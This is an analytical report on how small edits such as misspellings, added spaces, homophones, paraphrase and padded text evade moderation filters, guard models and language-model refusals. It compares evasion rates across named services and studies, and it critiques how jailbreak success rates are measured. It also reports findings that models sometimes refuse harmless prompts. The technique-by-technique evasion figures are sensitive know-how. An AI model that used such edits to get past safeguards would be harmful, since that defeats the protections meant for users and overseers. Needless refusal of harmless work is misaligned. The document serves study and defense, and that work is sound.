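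AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful messages overall. In the two collections of implied hate, it caught only 6 and 7 percent. A language model that checked the missed messages for swear words found none in 89.8 percent of them.

Labelling mistakes can't account for most of the messages AutoMod missed, because it also caught only 19 percent of the social media posts that every annotator had judged offensive. The collections do contain such mistakes, though, so some of the messages may not have been hateful.

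The researchers then chose 110 of the missed messages that were offensive but contained no slurs, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. Twitch blocked all 110. Blocking them was correct, and the new versions were more offensive than the originals, but changing one word was enough to get each message blocked. A blocklist may have caught some of them, because Twitch also seems to use one to stop some slurs before messages reach AutoMod.

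Reliance on words also caused AutoMod to block harmless messages. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using each of 20 sensitive phrases, for example to educate people or to encourage a group. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at its strictest. These sentences were chosen to be difficult, and AutoMod let through 84 percent of the harmless messages in the four collections.

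A stricter setting barely improved AutoMod's detection. In one of the collections of implied hate, it caught 6.3 percent of the hateful messages at the middle setting and 6.4 percent at the strictest. A lower threshold can't help much if the filter finds nothing in a message to score.

Shukla and colleagues also ran a small test of altered spellings, using 50 sensitive phrases. They had GPT-4o write one sentence with each phrase spelled normally and others with its spelling altered in different ways. AutoMod blocked all 50 sentences with the original spelling, so the share it missed after each edit is that edit's evasion rate.

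| Change | Mild example | Blocked | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | idiot | 100% | – |
| Respelled by sound | idiott | 42% | 58% |
| Space added | idi ot | 22% | 78% |
| Punctuation added | i.diot | 20% | 80% |
| Letters masked | i\*\*\*t | 4% | 96% |
| Letters reversed | toidi | 0% | 100% |

Each edit was tested on 50 sentences, and the results for spaces and punctuation differ by one sentence. The sentences were all different, so the wording around the phrase changed along with the spelling. The row for reversed letters should carry little weight, because many readers would not recognise the word either. AutoMod did better on a few very common slurs, catching every form except the reversed one. The researchers told Twitch about their findings before publishing them, and Twitch may have changed the filter since the test.

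### When removal changes the message

Each deleted word takes away part of the writer's message, which adding or misspelling words usually doesn't do. This limits how much can be removed, because once the harmful meaning is gone, letting the text through is no longer a filtering error.

A single word can be enough. Suppose the toy filter gives "never" a weight of +2 and the other words in this message a weight of zero:

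> You are never welcome here

The message scores 1, a probability of 0.73, so the filter blocks it. Removing "never" leaves "You are welcome here", which scores −1 and passes. The score falls just as it would if someone had found a gap in the filter, but the sentence now means the opposite and should pass.

Leave-one-out testing gives "never" a value of 2 here, but it can't show whether the filter is right to depend on that word. "Nobody likes you, idiot" is still hurtful without "idiot", so a filter that lets the shortened message through depends too much on that word. Deleting "never" from "You are never welcome here" removes the hurtful meaning, so the filter is right to depend on it. Someone has to read the shortened text to tell the two cases apart.

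Failing to check whether edited messages are still harmful can badly distort an evasion rate. Suppose a tester deletes a word from each of 100 messages that a filter caught, and 50 of the shortened messages pass. The evasion rate appears to be 50 percent. A reader then finds that only 60 of the shortened messages are still harmful, and that 15 of those 60 passed. The other 35 that passed were harmless, so the evasion rate among messages that stayed harmful is 25 percent.

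Deletion can also make a message vague without reversing its meaning. For example, removing "insulting" from "Write an insulting card for my brother" leaves a request for an ordinary card. If earlier messages make the missing word obvious, a person or language model may still understand what the writer wants. A tester then has to judge the shortened text together with those messages, because words that make a harmful request in one chat may mean nothing in another.

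## Why does an edit beat one filter and fail against another?

Most evasion rates are measured on a single filter, so it is unclear whether an edit succeeded because it was good or the filter was weak. Finding out requires testing the same edits on several filters, which is rarely done with commercial services. According to *Lost in Moderation*, earlier research looked mainly at Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

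Wang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons in 2023, using a method called metamorphic testing. Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct answer, but for moderation someone must first decide the correct answer for every test message. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether two outputs of the same program have a relation that the tester has specified. For example, a filter that flags "You are an idiot" should also flag "You are an idi ot". If it flags only the first, the tester knows it has made a mistake without anyone having to label the second message.

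The relation is valid only if the edit preserves the meaning. It also can't reveal a harmful message that the filter misses both before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues therefore started from messages that each filter had caught, so their "error finding rate" is an evasion rate. Because they edited only toxic messages, their results include no false positive rates.

### The same edits on four filters

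Wang and colleagues tested three commercial services (Google's Perspective and the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei) and two academic models based on BERT, one for abuse and one for spam. For every edit except added text, a program picked the 20 words most typical of each collection of toxic messages and altered every occurrence. The table gives evasion rates for abusive messages.

| Edit | Mild example | Google | Academic model | Baidu | Huawei |
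|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols added | i\*diot | 57.1% | 88.9% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Letters added | idiiot | 72.7% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Letters masked | idi\*t | 50.8% | 88.9% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Letters swapped | idoit | 64.3% | 66.2% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Look-alike letters | ïdiot | 19.4% | 91.2% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Homophones | nite | 73.4% | 85.6% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Words split | id iot | 68.2% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
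| Harmless text around the message | – | 41.7% | 4.6% | 24.7% | 0% |

In the study's results table, the row labeled "Visual Split" is for words split by a space. It is listed among the word-level edits, where inserting a space is the only splitting method. Breaking a letter into look-alike parts, such as "VV" for "W", has a separate row.

The four columns don't all cover the same messages. Judging by the message counts, Google's service and the academic model received English messages, while Baidu's and Huawei's services received Chinese ones. The difference between 68.2 percent and 0 for split words could therefore come from the languages as well as the filters. It is safer to compare filters that received messages in the same language.

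In the English pair, Google's service handled look-alike letters far better than the academic model did, but handled harmless added text far worse. In the Chinese pair, Baidu's filter missed fewer messages than Huawei's after almost every edit, but missed more after harmless text was added.

A filter that catches little abuse can also have a low evasion rate. Before any edits, Google's service caught 80 percent of its abusive messages, Baidu's 65 percent and Huawei's 39 percent. Adding harmless text had an evasion rate of zero against Huawei's filter, but that filter would still catch the smallest share of the padded messages. The evasion rates imply that Google's would catch about 47 percent, Baidu's 49 percent and Huawei's 39 percent, assuming the added text did not cause a filter to catch messages it had missed before.

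The table is more useful for testing explanations than for rating companies, because the services have changed since 2023. The figures also reflect heavier editing than a single typo. When the program altered only half of the target words in each message, evasion rates fell considerably.

### Cleaning the text first

Wang and colleagues think the commercial services did better than the academic models partly because the services clean up text before checking it. They cite Baidu's patent *Method and equipment for determining sensitivity of target text* (2011), which, by their account, includes removing unusual characters such as asterisks and hash signs and turning decorative characters into ordinary ones.

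The patent's abstract describes the next step, in which the software checks the text for obviously sensitive words and for "hidden" words that seem harmless but often appear alongside sensitive ones. It then combines the words' weights into a verdict. The patent is inactive and dates from twelve years before the test, so it is weak evidence of what Baidu's service did in 2023.

The evasion rates are better evidence. If software deletes asterisks, "i\*diot" turns back into "idiot", but "idi\*t" becomes "idit" because the "o" is still missing. A filter that cleans text this way should catch added symbols and miss masked letters. Against Baidu's filter, added symbols succeeded 0 percent of the time and masked letters 19.8 percent. Huawei's rates were 2.2 and 50.3 percent. Google's were 57.1 and 50.8 percent, which gives no sign that it deletes symbols first.

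Cleaning also happens before a filter sorts texts into categories, so it should help equally in every category. Wang and colleagues tested the two Chinese services on advertisements and pornography as well as abuse. Added symbols never got past Baidu's filter in any category and got past Huawei's at most 2.2 percent of the time. Split words never got past either filter. No other edit to the wording had such consistently low success rates.

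A filter can remove added spaces much more easily in Chinese, which normally has none between words. Removing every space from an English message would produce text like "Youareanidiot", and Gröndahl and colleagues found that missing spaces made all seven of their classifiers perform worse. An English filter therefore has to work out which spaces to remove. Most messages with added spaces got through in the Twitch audit, which suggests that this was still a problem in early 2025.

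The part of the patent about decorative characters doesn't fit the results as well. Look-alikes got past Baidu's filter in 28 percent of abuse cases and 51 percent of advertisements. In Chinese, a look-alike is often a different real character rather than a decorative version of the same one, so software can't simply convert it back.

### Tokens and training examples

An edit often changes the tokens a classifier receives, but this doesn't determine the verdict. The two academic models are both versions of BERT, which normally come with the same kind of tokeniser, yet added symbols had an evasion rate of 88.9 percent against the abuse model and 28.8 percent against the spam model. The messages, training data and model sizes all differed.

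The evidence that training data matters is more direct. Wang and colleagues trained another BERT classifier on abusive tweets, then retrained it with 300 edited messages that it had missed. The evasion rate for split words fell from 71.3 to 2.0 percent with the same tokeniser. The test edits came from the same program as the edits used in retraining, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle new kinds of edits.

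The results fit two explanations for Google's low rate for look-alike letters. The service may have converted unusual letters to plain ones, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or the model may have learned from examples that "ïdiot" means "idiot". Most of the look-alikes in the English test came from the Greek and German alphabets, which either method could handle.

### Different categories, different rates

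An edit can also work in one category and fail in another on the same service. Split words got past Google's filter in 68.2 percent of abuse cases but only 8.3 percent of pornographic ones. Services often give each category its own score and threshold, so a low threshold for pornography is an obvious explanation.

A difference in thresholds alone should make every edit less effective in the stricter category. On Google's service, eight of the eleven edits with published rates were less effective for pornography than for abuse, but three were more effective. Adding harmless text, for example, worked 50.0 percent of the time for pornography and 41.7 percent for abuse. Google's service also caught only 31 percent of the unedited pornographic messages, which doesn't suggest a stricter standard for pornography. The later test therefore probably included only the most explicit messages, and many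 of these may have contained other words that signaled pornography and that the program didn't edit.

Baidu's results for advertisements suggest a different cause. Seven ways of altering a word, including swapped characters, homophones and abbreviations, all had evasion rates between 47 and 52 percent. The type of change apparently hardly mattered, as long as the filter no longer matched the word. For about half of the advertisements it had caught, the filter seems to have relied on those words. Adding harmless text, which leaves the words intact, had an evasion rate of only 8.5 percent.

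Baidu's service caught only 28 percent of the unedited advertisements. Wang and colleagues suggest that its weaker results on advertisements might have to do with its income from advertising. But leniency doesn't explain why respelling worked so much better than padding, since either edit should work on a message that barely crosses the threshold.

### How much of the text counts

Adding harmless text can work only against filters whose verdict depends on the whole message. Its success rate against Huawei's filter was 0 in all three categories, while respelling often got past that filter. A blocklist would produce this pattern, and so would a filter that scores each sentence and acts on the highest score. The verdicts of Baidu's and Google's filters evidently depended partly on the rest of the message.

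Wang and colleagues credit the academic models' resistance to padding to attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weighs each token against the others. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because Berezin and colleagues lowered the scores of many classifiers that use it by adding friendly words. The BERT classifier, which also uses attention, missed 12 percent of padded messages before Wang and colleagues retrained it. The padding was also light, with one harmless sentence before or after the message, so the results don't show what would happen with fifty sentences or with a text longer than a filter's input limit.

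### Four services and rewritten comments

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, also gave several commercial filters the same texts: OpenAI's text-only moderation model (now retired), Perspective, Google Cloud's moderation service and a classifier from Clarifai. One edit translated a sentence into German and back, and the other had GPT-3.5 rewrite the whole comment. The table shows how each edit changed the percentage of comments that each service flagged in two of the five collections.

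| Service | Comments mentioning sexual orientation, translated | Same comments, rewritten | Political Reddit comments, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 31.8 | 20.1 |
| Perspective | 2.6 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| Google Cloud | 3.7 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| Clarifai | 2.9 | 8.9 | 12.8 |

These numbers are not evasion rates, and they don't show which filters are easier to evade. Suppose a filter flags 30 of 100 comments, and rewriting the comments removes 20 of those flags but adds 5 new ones. The share of flagged comments falls by 15 points, but the evasion rate is 67 percent (20 of 30) if all 30 comments are still harmful.

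The gap was about as large in the real data. Rewriting got 65 percent of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's model had flagged past it. Clarifai had the smallest changes in the table for rewritten comments, but it also stopped flagging most of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. It probably looks stable because it flagged few comments to begin with.

Some of the comments that passed were no longer harmful, because GPT-3.5 tended to replace rude words with polite ones, such as "crap" with "low-quality products". Achara and Chhabra read 100 harmful Reddit comments after rewriting and found that 16 had become harmless. If the same share applied to the comments OpenAI's model had flagged, and all the harmless ones were among those that got through, the evasion rate would still be about 58 percent.

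Translation changed far less than rewriting did on all four services. It altered only one sentence per comment and didn't tend to remove insults. The contrast again suggests that these filters depended heavily on particular words.

### Word matching in Chinese chatbots

Some of the newest language models still have keyword filters in front of them. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025, they asked each one 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the traffic between their browser and each service, which shows whether the service blocked the question, the web search or the reply.

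Some services blocked far more than others. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. A question that needs an edit to get past one service's filter might therefore get past another's unchanged.

Ablove and colleagues took the names and other sensitive terms from each blocked question and sent them alone and in combination to find out what triggered the block. Every question that a service blocked before searching or answering contained at least one word or combination that triggered the filter by itself. Changing the spelling of these terms in English, or using homophones in Chinese, eventually got all of these questions through. The researchers kept trying until something worked, so this result doesn't show how often a first attempt works.

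They infer that the services rely on traditional keyword filtering. The test supports the idea that the services rely on words, but it can't prove that they use a blocklist, because the toy filter from earlier sections also blocks "idiot" on its own and uses weights instead of a list.

Differences between languages also suggest that some filters match text against a list, which has to contain each translation separately. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but largely different ones in English. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified but not Traditional Chinese. A filter that judged meaning should treat these versions alike, though a classifier trained unevenly across languages could also produce some of the gaps.

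Filters on replies were less predictable than filters on questions. Four of the five services blocked the same questions in every run, but of 349 questions with a blocked reply, only 29 had the reply blocked in all five runs. This variation may come from the replies rather than the filters, since a language model words its reply differently each time and a trigger may appear in one reply and not in the next. Ablove and colleagues could also influence the wording of the replies enough to get past these filters, so replies won't always reach the filter in ordinary spelling.

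### Guard models and severe harms

Guard models don't depend on a fixed word list, but their resistance varies at least as much. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guards and moderation services in *POLY-GUARD*, using more than 100,000 texts based on real safety policies. They then attacked the five most advanced guards by adding text that a program had tuned to mislead them. This takes more work than a simple edit, so the results don't show how often adding a friendly opening would work.

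The comparison is unusually fair because it includes only harmful texts that all five guards caught before the extra text was added. The following shares got through once it was added.

| Guard | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o instructed to act as a guard | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary text would not have predicted this order. Before the attack, Granite Guardian had an average F1 of about 0.75 and WildGuard about 0.72. Evasion rates also varied by subject. WildGuard's was 4 percent for finance and 36 percent for European data protection.

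Kang and colleagues also compared harms of different severity, using the categories of the EU's AI Act. The attack worked much less often on practices that the law prohibits, such as manipulating people with hidden messages, than on less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. It almost never evaded WildGuard on prohibited practices.

They offer two explanations: severe harms are easier to recognise, and developers train guards more thoroughly on them. A third possibility is that severe harms score further above the threshold, so an edit has to lower the score more. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one of the eight subject areas in the test. The categories also reflect legal status, which is only a rough measure of harm. If the pattern holds more widely, evasion rates for mild insults will overstate how often the same edit hides a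 serious threat.

An edit is unnecessary if a filter doesn't cover the harm at all. OpenAI's omni-moderation model caught 47 percent of the unedited cybersecurity violations in the same test but only 0.1 percent of those involving code generation.

### Same meaning, different verdict

A guard's verdict can change with the wording of a text even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two refusals that Llama Guard-style guards should classify as safe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

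They tested six guards on replies from a language model. The same model paraphrased each reply and checked that the meaning was the same. The table shows the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. The columns group replies by the guard's score for the original, where a score near 1 means safe.

| Guard | Parameters | Original clearly unsafe (0–0.25) | Original uncertain | Original clearly safe (0.75–1) |
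|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing hardly ever changed "safe" verdicts, but it often changed confident "unsafe" ones, which is the change needed to get a harmful text through. A high rate can come from paraphrases that each rarely work, because the rate counts a reply if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict, and so rises with the number tried. If each paraphrase had a 5 percent chance of changing the verdict, ten independent ones would give a rate of 40 percent.

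Some of the changed verdicts may also have been corrections. The replies had no human labels, so a guard may have wrongly marked a harmless reply "unsafe" and then judged its paraphrase correctly. The groups of unsafe replies may also have been small, since 35.7 percent could be 5 out of 14. The results show that wording affects these guards, but they don't measure how often a paraphrase gets a harmful reply past them.

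Unusual style also made verdicts on harmless replies less stable. When Pinneri and Louizos had replies rewritten in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the larger Granite Guardian changed 18.9 percent of its confident "safe" verdicts, compared with 0.06 percent for ordinary paraphrases. A guard this sensitive to odd wording may catch some edited abuse, but it may also flag people who are only playing with language.

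### When the reader understands more than the filter

Many of these failures can be explained by the filter being worse at interpreting altered text than the person or model that receives it. The clearest example is the Chinese chatbots, whose filters missed questions with altered names and terms while the models behind them gave relevant answers. Ablove and colleagues observed both results on working services, though they didn't set out to measure this gap. Yang and colleagues' work on visual layout shows the same gap between filters and human readers.

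A gap in ability between the guard and the target model explains only some failures. A guard can fail because it can't interpret a message, or because something else in the input changes its verdict on a message it can interpret. A more capable guard mainly helps with the first problem. Kang and colleagues demonstrated the second with GPT-4o by adding to harmful texts without changing the originals. GPT-4o had correctly flagged every original, so it could evidently interpret them, but it let 64.5 percent through after the additions.

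A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. In the paraphrase test, the larger model in each of the three families changed its verdict slightly less often on average, but the larger Granite Guardian was less stable than the smaller one on clearly unsafe replies.

Kang and colleagues conclude that smaller guards are sometimes better, citing an average F1 of 0.485 for the smallest Llama Guard 3 and 0.423 for the larger version. This is misleading. Half of the test texts were harmful, and the published figures imply that the small guard caught about half of those and that about half of its flags were correct, which is no better than chance. The larger guard missed more harmful texts in several areas, but its flags were better than chance. In cybersecurity, about 98 percent of them were correct.

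A developer can find out whether a guard more often misreads edited messages or misjudges them by asking it to restate each message in plain words before judging it. If the guard can't recover the insult from "You are an idoit", it needs to get better at reading edited text or be given cleaner input. If it restates the insult correctly but still lets the message through, the problem is in how it judges messages.

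## Do the edits also get past the language model's own refusals?

Once a social network post passes the filter, people can read it. To succeed, a harmful request to a language model must also get a useful answer. The model may refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests whether or not a separate filter checks the prompt.

An edit that confuses a filter doesn't automatically get around the language model's refusal training. A model that reads "idoit" as "idiot" can also recognise a request for an insult. But its refusals may be less reliable on altered text if it learned them mostly from requests in ordinary spelling.

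### Four hurdles

To succeed, an edited request has to pass the input filter, remain understandable to the model, avoid a refusal, and produce a reply that passes any output filter. The chances in this table are invented, and each applies only to requests that have passed all the steps above it.

| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it |
|---|---|
| The input filter misses the request | 0.3 |
| The model understands the request | 0.9 |
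| The model answers instead of refusing | 0.05 |
| The output filter misses the reply | 0.2 |

The chance of clearing all four is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0027$$

or 27 in 10,000. Someone who tested only the input filter would report an evasion rate of 30 percent, more than a hundred times as high.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong result, because the filter and the model may fail on the same requests. Suppose the model would answer 5 percent of all the requests it understands, and all of these are among the 30 percent that the filter misses. The model then answers one in six of the requests that reach it, rather than one in twenty, and the overall chance rises to 0.009.

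An edit that helps a request pass the input filter can also make it harder for the model to understand. If heavier misspelling raised the chance of passing the filter from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the chance of being understood from 0.9 to 0.4, the share of requests that both passed the filter and were understood would fall from 27 to 24 percent.

### Repeated attempts

A person can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

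$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.0027 and 100 attempts, this is about 24 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. The table shows three ways the average chance per attempt could be 0.27 percent.

| How the chances are spread | Requests answered at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.27% chance | 24% |
| One request in 10 has a 2.7% chance, the rest none | 9% |
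| One request in 100 has a 27% chance, the rest none | 1% |

In the last case, retrying hardly helps, because the model refuses 99 of the 100 requests every time. But someone who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

Monitoring changes the sum more. Suppose the service closes an account after the input filter has blocked five of its requests. The filter blocks 70 percent of attempts, so most people would lose the account after about seven. The chance of a success before the fifth block is

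$$1-\left(\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.0027}\right)^5 \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percent, however many attempts the person had planned. They would need about 14 accounts to get back to 24 percent, so this protection depends on how easily people can open new ones.

Some companies restrict suspicious accounts without closing them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at its release in September 2026. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring systems take in more context. Later attempts from such an account are therefore less likely to succeed than the first.

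### Small changes to ordinary prompts

Language models can be sensitive to changes that no person would care about. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 on questions from 11 ordinary tasks, such as judging grammar, detecting sarcasm and labelling comments as toxic. They ran the tests in December 2023 and early January 2024, and set the models to favour the most probable token at each step to limit random variation.

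Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. The added spaces had no effect on Llama because its software removed them before the model received the prompt. Greetings and a closing "Thank you" also changed many answers, and turning the question into a command usually changed more. Larger models generally changed their answers less often.

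ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed. It gave 78.6 percent correct answers with the standard prompt, 78.4 percent with a space at the end, and 78.0 percent with a greeting or a thank-you. The 0.2-point drop from adding a space is about 22 fewer correct answers, so most of the changed answers must have offset each other or gone from one wrong answer to another.

These changes were not reliably limited to borderline cases. Salinas and Morstatter used toxic comments that at least 100 people had labelled, and compared how much people disagreed about a comment with how much a model's answers varied. For small edits, the correlation was weak, and its direction depended on the model.

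These figures come from old models doing harmless tasks, so they don't show that adding a space can overcome a refusal. The study did show that added text can cause refusals. When the researchers put either of two well-known jailbreaks (texts meant to make a model ignore its refusal training) before the same harmless questions, about 90 percent of ChatGPT's responses were invalid, mostly because it refused to answer.

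Refusals can also depend on wording even without a jailbreak. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found that models sometimes refused a harmless prompt but answered a paraphrase of it. Models that refused more often were not always less consistent, so you can't tell from a model's refusal rate how much its decisions depend on wording.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that substituting words in harmful prompts lowered refusal rates by 8 to 20 percentage points in five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The largest model had the smallest drop, 7.6 points, but its refusal rate fell by 24 points on a second set of prompts.

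The substitution reduced refusals without producing many more harmful answers. The share of replies that a guard model classified as harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points, and by less than half a point in the two largest models. A model that doesn't openly refuse can still give a harmless reply, such as general advice, so a test that counts every reply without a refusal as a successful attack will overstate the danger.

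### Seven small open models

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested more directly how the parts of a prompt affect harmful answers. They gave 520 harmful requests to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and switched three elements on and off: a system instruction to be cautious and harmless, an instruction about how to begin the reply, and an attack that altered the request or added text to it.

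Another language model rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and the attack success rate is the share of requests whose reply scored 3 or more. The table shows the results for the attack most like a simple edit, which added a phrase before the request to put emotional pressure on the model. The first results column is for prompts with all three elements, and each of the other columns leaves one out. An asterisk marks a difference from the full prompt that was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it.

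| Model | All three elements | No cautious instruction | No reply instruction | No emotional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.5–4% | 11% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 0–0.1% | 0.1%\* | 0%\* | 0%\* |
| Vicuna | 57% or 91% | – | 5% | 57% |
| Zephyr, trained on example replies | 85% | 94% | 49% | 80% |
| Zephyr, trained on preferences | 9% | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| Mistral, trained on example replies | 17% | 24% | 0.9% | 22% |
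| Mistral, trained on preferences | 15% | 8% | 0.1% | 14%\* |

Sixteen of the 20 differences were statistically significant, but they did not all go in the same direction. The emotional phrase lowered the success rate in three models. In one version of Zephyr the rate fell from 20 to 9 percent, but in the other it rose from 80 to 85 percent. The cautious instruction made four models safer but nearly doubled the success rate in one version of Mistral. The reply instruction had the largest effects and also made one model safer.

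A statistically significant effect can also be small. The 5-percentage-point rise in the success rate for the second version of Zephyr amounts to about 26 of 520 requests. Machado and colleagues ran the significance test on the scores from 1 to 5, not on the success rates. If the phrase had no effect, the chance of a difference in scores at least as large as the one they found was 0.2 percent.

Some of the published figures conflict. The success rate against Vicuna with all three elements is 57 percent in one comparison and 91 percent in another, so the phrase raised it either by 34 points or not at all. An attack that shuffled and capitalised letters is closer to misspelling, but the study reports success rates of both 34 and 85 percent against the same version of Zephyr with the same elements switched on. Those results can't support a conclusion about misspellings.

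The choice of judge mattered more than most of the prompt elements. When Llama Guard judged the results for the emotional phrase, the success rate was 6 percent instead of 85 for one version of Zephyr, and 60 percent instead of 17 for one version of Mistral. Machado and colleagues describe the two judges' results as similar. Both sets of results show that success rates vary with the prompt, but they differ on which models are safe. Llama Guard also produced some unusable verdicts. The other judge's verdicts closely matched those of three human raters, but the comparison covered only 52 replies, all from one model.

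Analysis of this kind is rare. Of 40 papers on language model safety, Machado and colleagues counted only four, or 10 percent, as using statistical methods to examine attack success rates more closely. Two of those used statistics for other purposes, such as measuring agreement between annotators, so a stricter count is about 5 percent. Without such an analysis, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two edits is larger than the variation between runs.

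### Best of many, or average?

An attack success rate can be high because the researchers made many attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that these rates usually measure the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts. If a tester tries 50 versions of a request and one works, a best-of-many rate counts that request as a full success, while an average over attempts would count it as 2 percent.

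The average estimates how often a first attempt works, which matters when many people each try something once. The best-of-many rate is closer to the risk from one persistent person whom the service doesn't stop. It should always be reported with the number of attempts, because even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 98 percent chance over 392 independent attempts.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies per request, while the second came from a single reply, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better.

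They also tested repetition without a jailbreak, sending each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a setting that made its replies unusually random. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of the same prompts reported 31 percent for a single attempt and 88 percent for its best jailbreak, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83 and 88 percent aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little to plain repetition.

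A test of simple edits needs the same control. If someone sends 50 misspelled versions of a request and one gets an answer, they should also send the original 50 times. Otherwise they may credit the misspelling for an answer that came from random variation in the model's replies.

Some of the prompts may also be harmless. One of the 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, a request that Chouldechova and colleagues say would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Answering it is not a safety failure, but it raises the success rate.

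Mistakes by the judge add to the problem. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

If the true rate is 0.0027, as in the invented example, and the judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, the reported rate is 1.2 percent. That is more than four times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Best-of-many testing adds to the problem because the judge can make a mistake on each attempt. Over 100 attempts, if the judge's mistakes are independent, the tester would report at least one success for 71 percent of requests instead of 24 percent.

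Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide rare but severe failures. When Pinneri and Louizos tested Llama Guard on reworded refusals, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" had an average safety score of 0.98 across prompts, almost the same as the original refusal's 0.999. But for at least one prompt, the two scores differed by 0.96, so an output filter like this could block a harmless refusal even if it worked almost perfectly on average.

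### Current frontier models

No published figure seems to show how often simple rewording alone gets past the refusals of a current frontier model, one of the most capable available. Developers mostly report how their models handle plain harmful requests or much more elaborate attacks.

On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the tests measure resistance to jailbreaks, so the 8.5 percent of requests it didn't refuse is not an estimate of how often a typo or a friendly opening would work.

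OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's broader jailbreak evaluations. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the test also measures whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

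OpenAI ran these evaluations without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products, so of the four hurdles, they measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI says those safeguards make jailbreaks much more difficult. But the model's refusals and the classifiers could still fail on the same requests, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to calculate the chance of getting through the whole system.

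The system card uses both best-of-many and average rates. When attackers can adapt over several messages, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. For harmful instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page, OpenAI reports an average. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attack independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 19 percent of the time.

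Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that the model maintained a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) put the rate of harmless replies at 98.76 percent for an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, with a margin of error of 0.29 points. That margin reflects how precisely Anthropic measured the average in English and doesn't indicate how much the rate would change if users reworded their requests.

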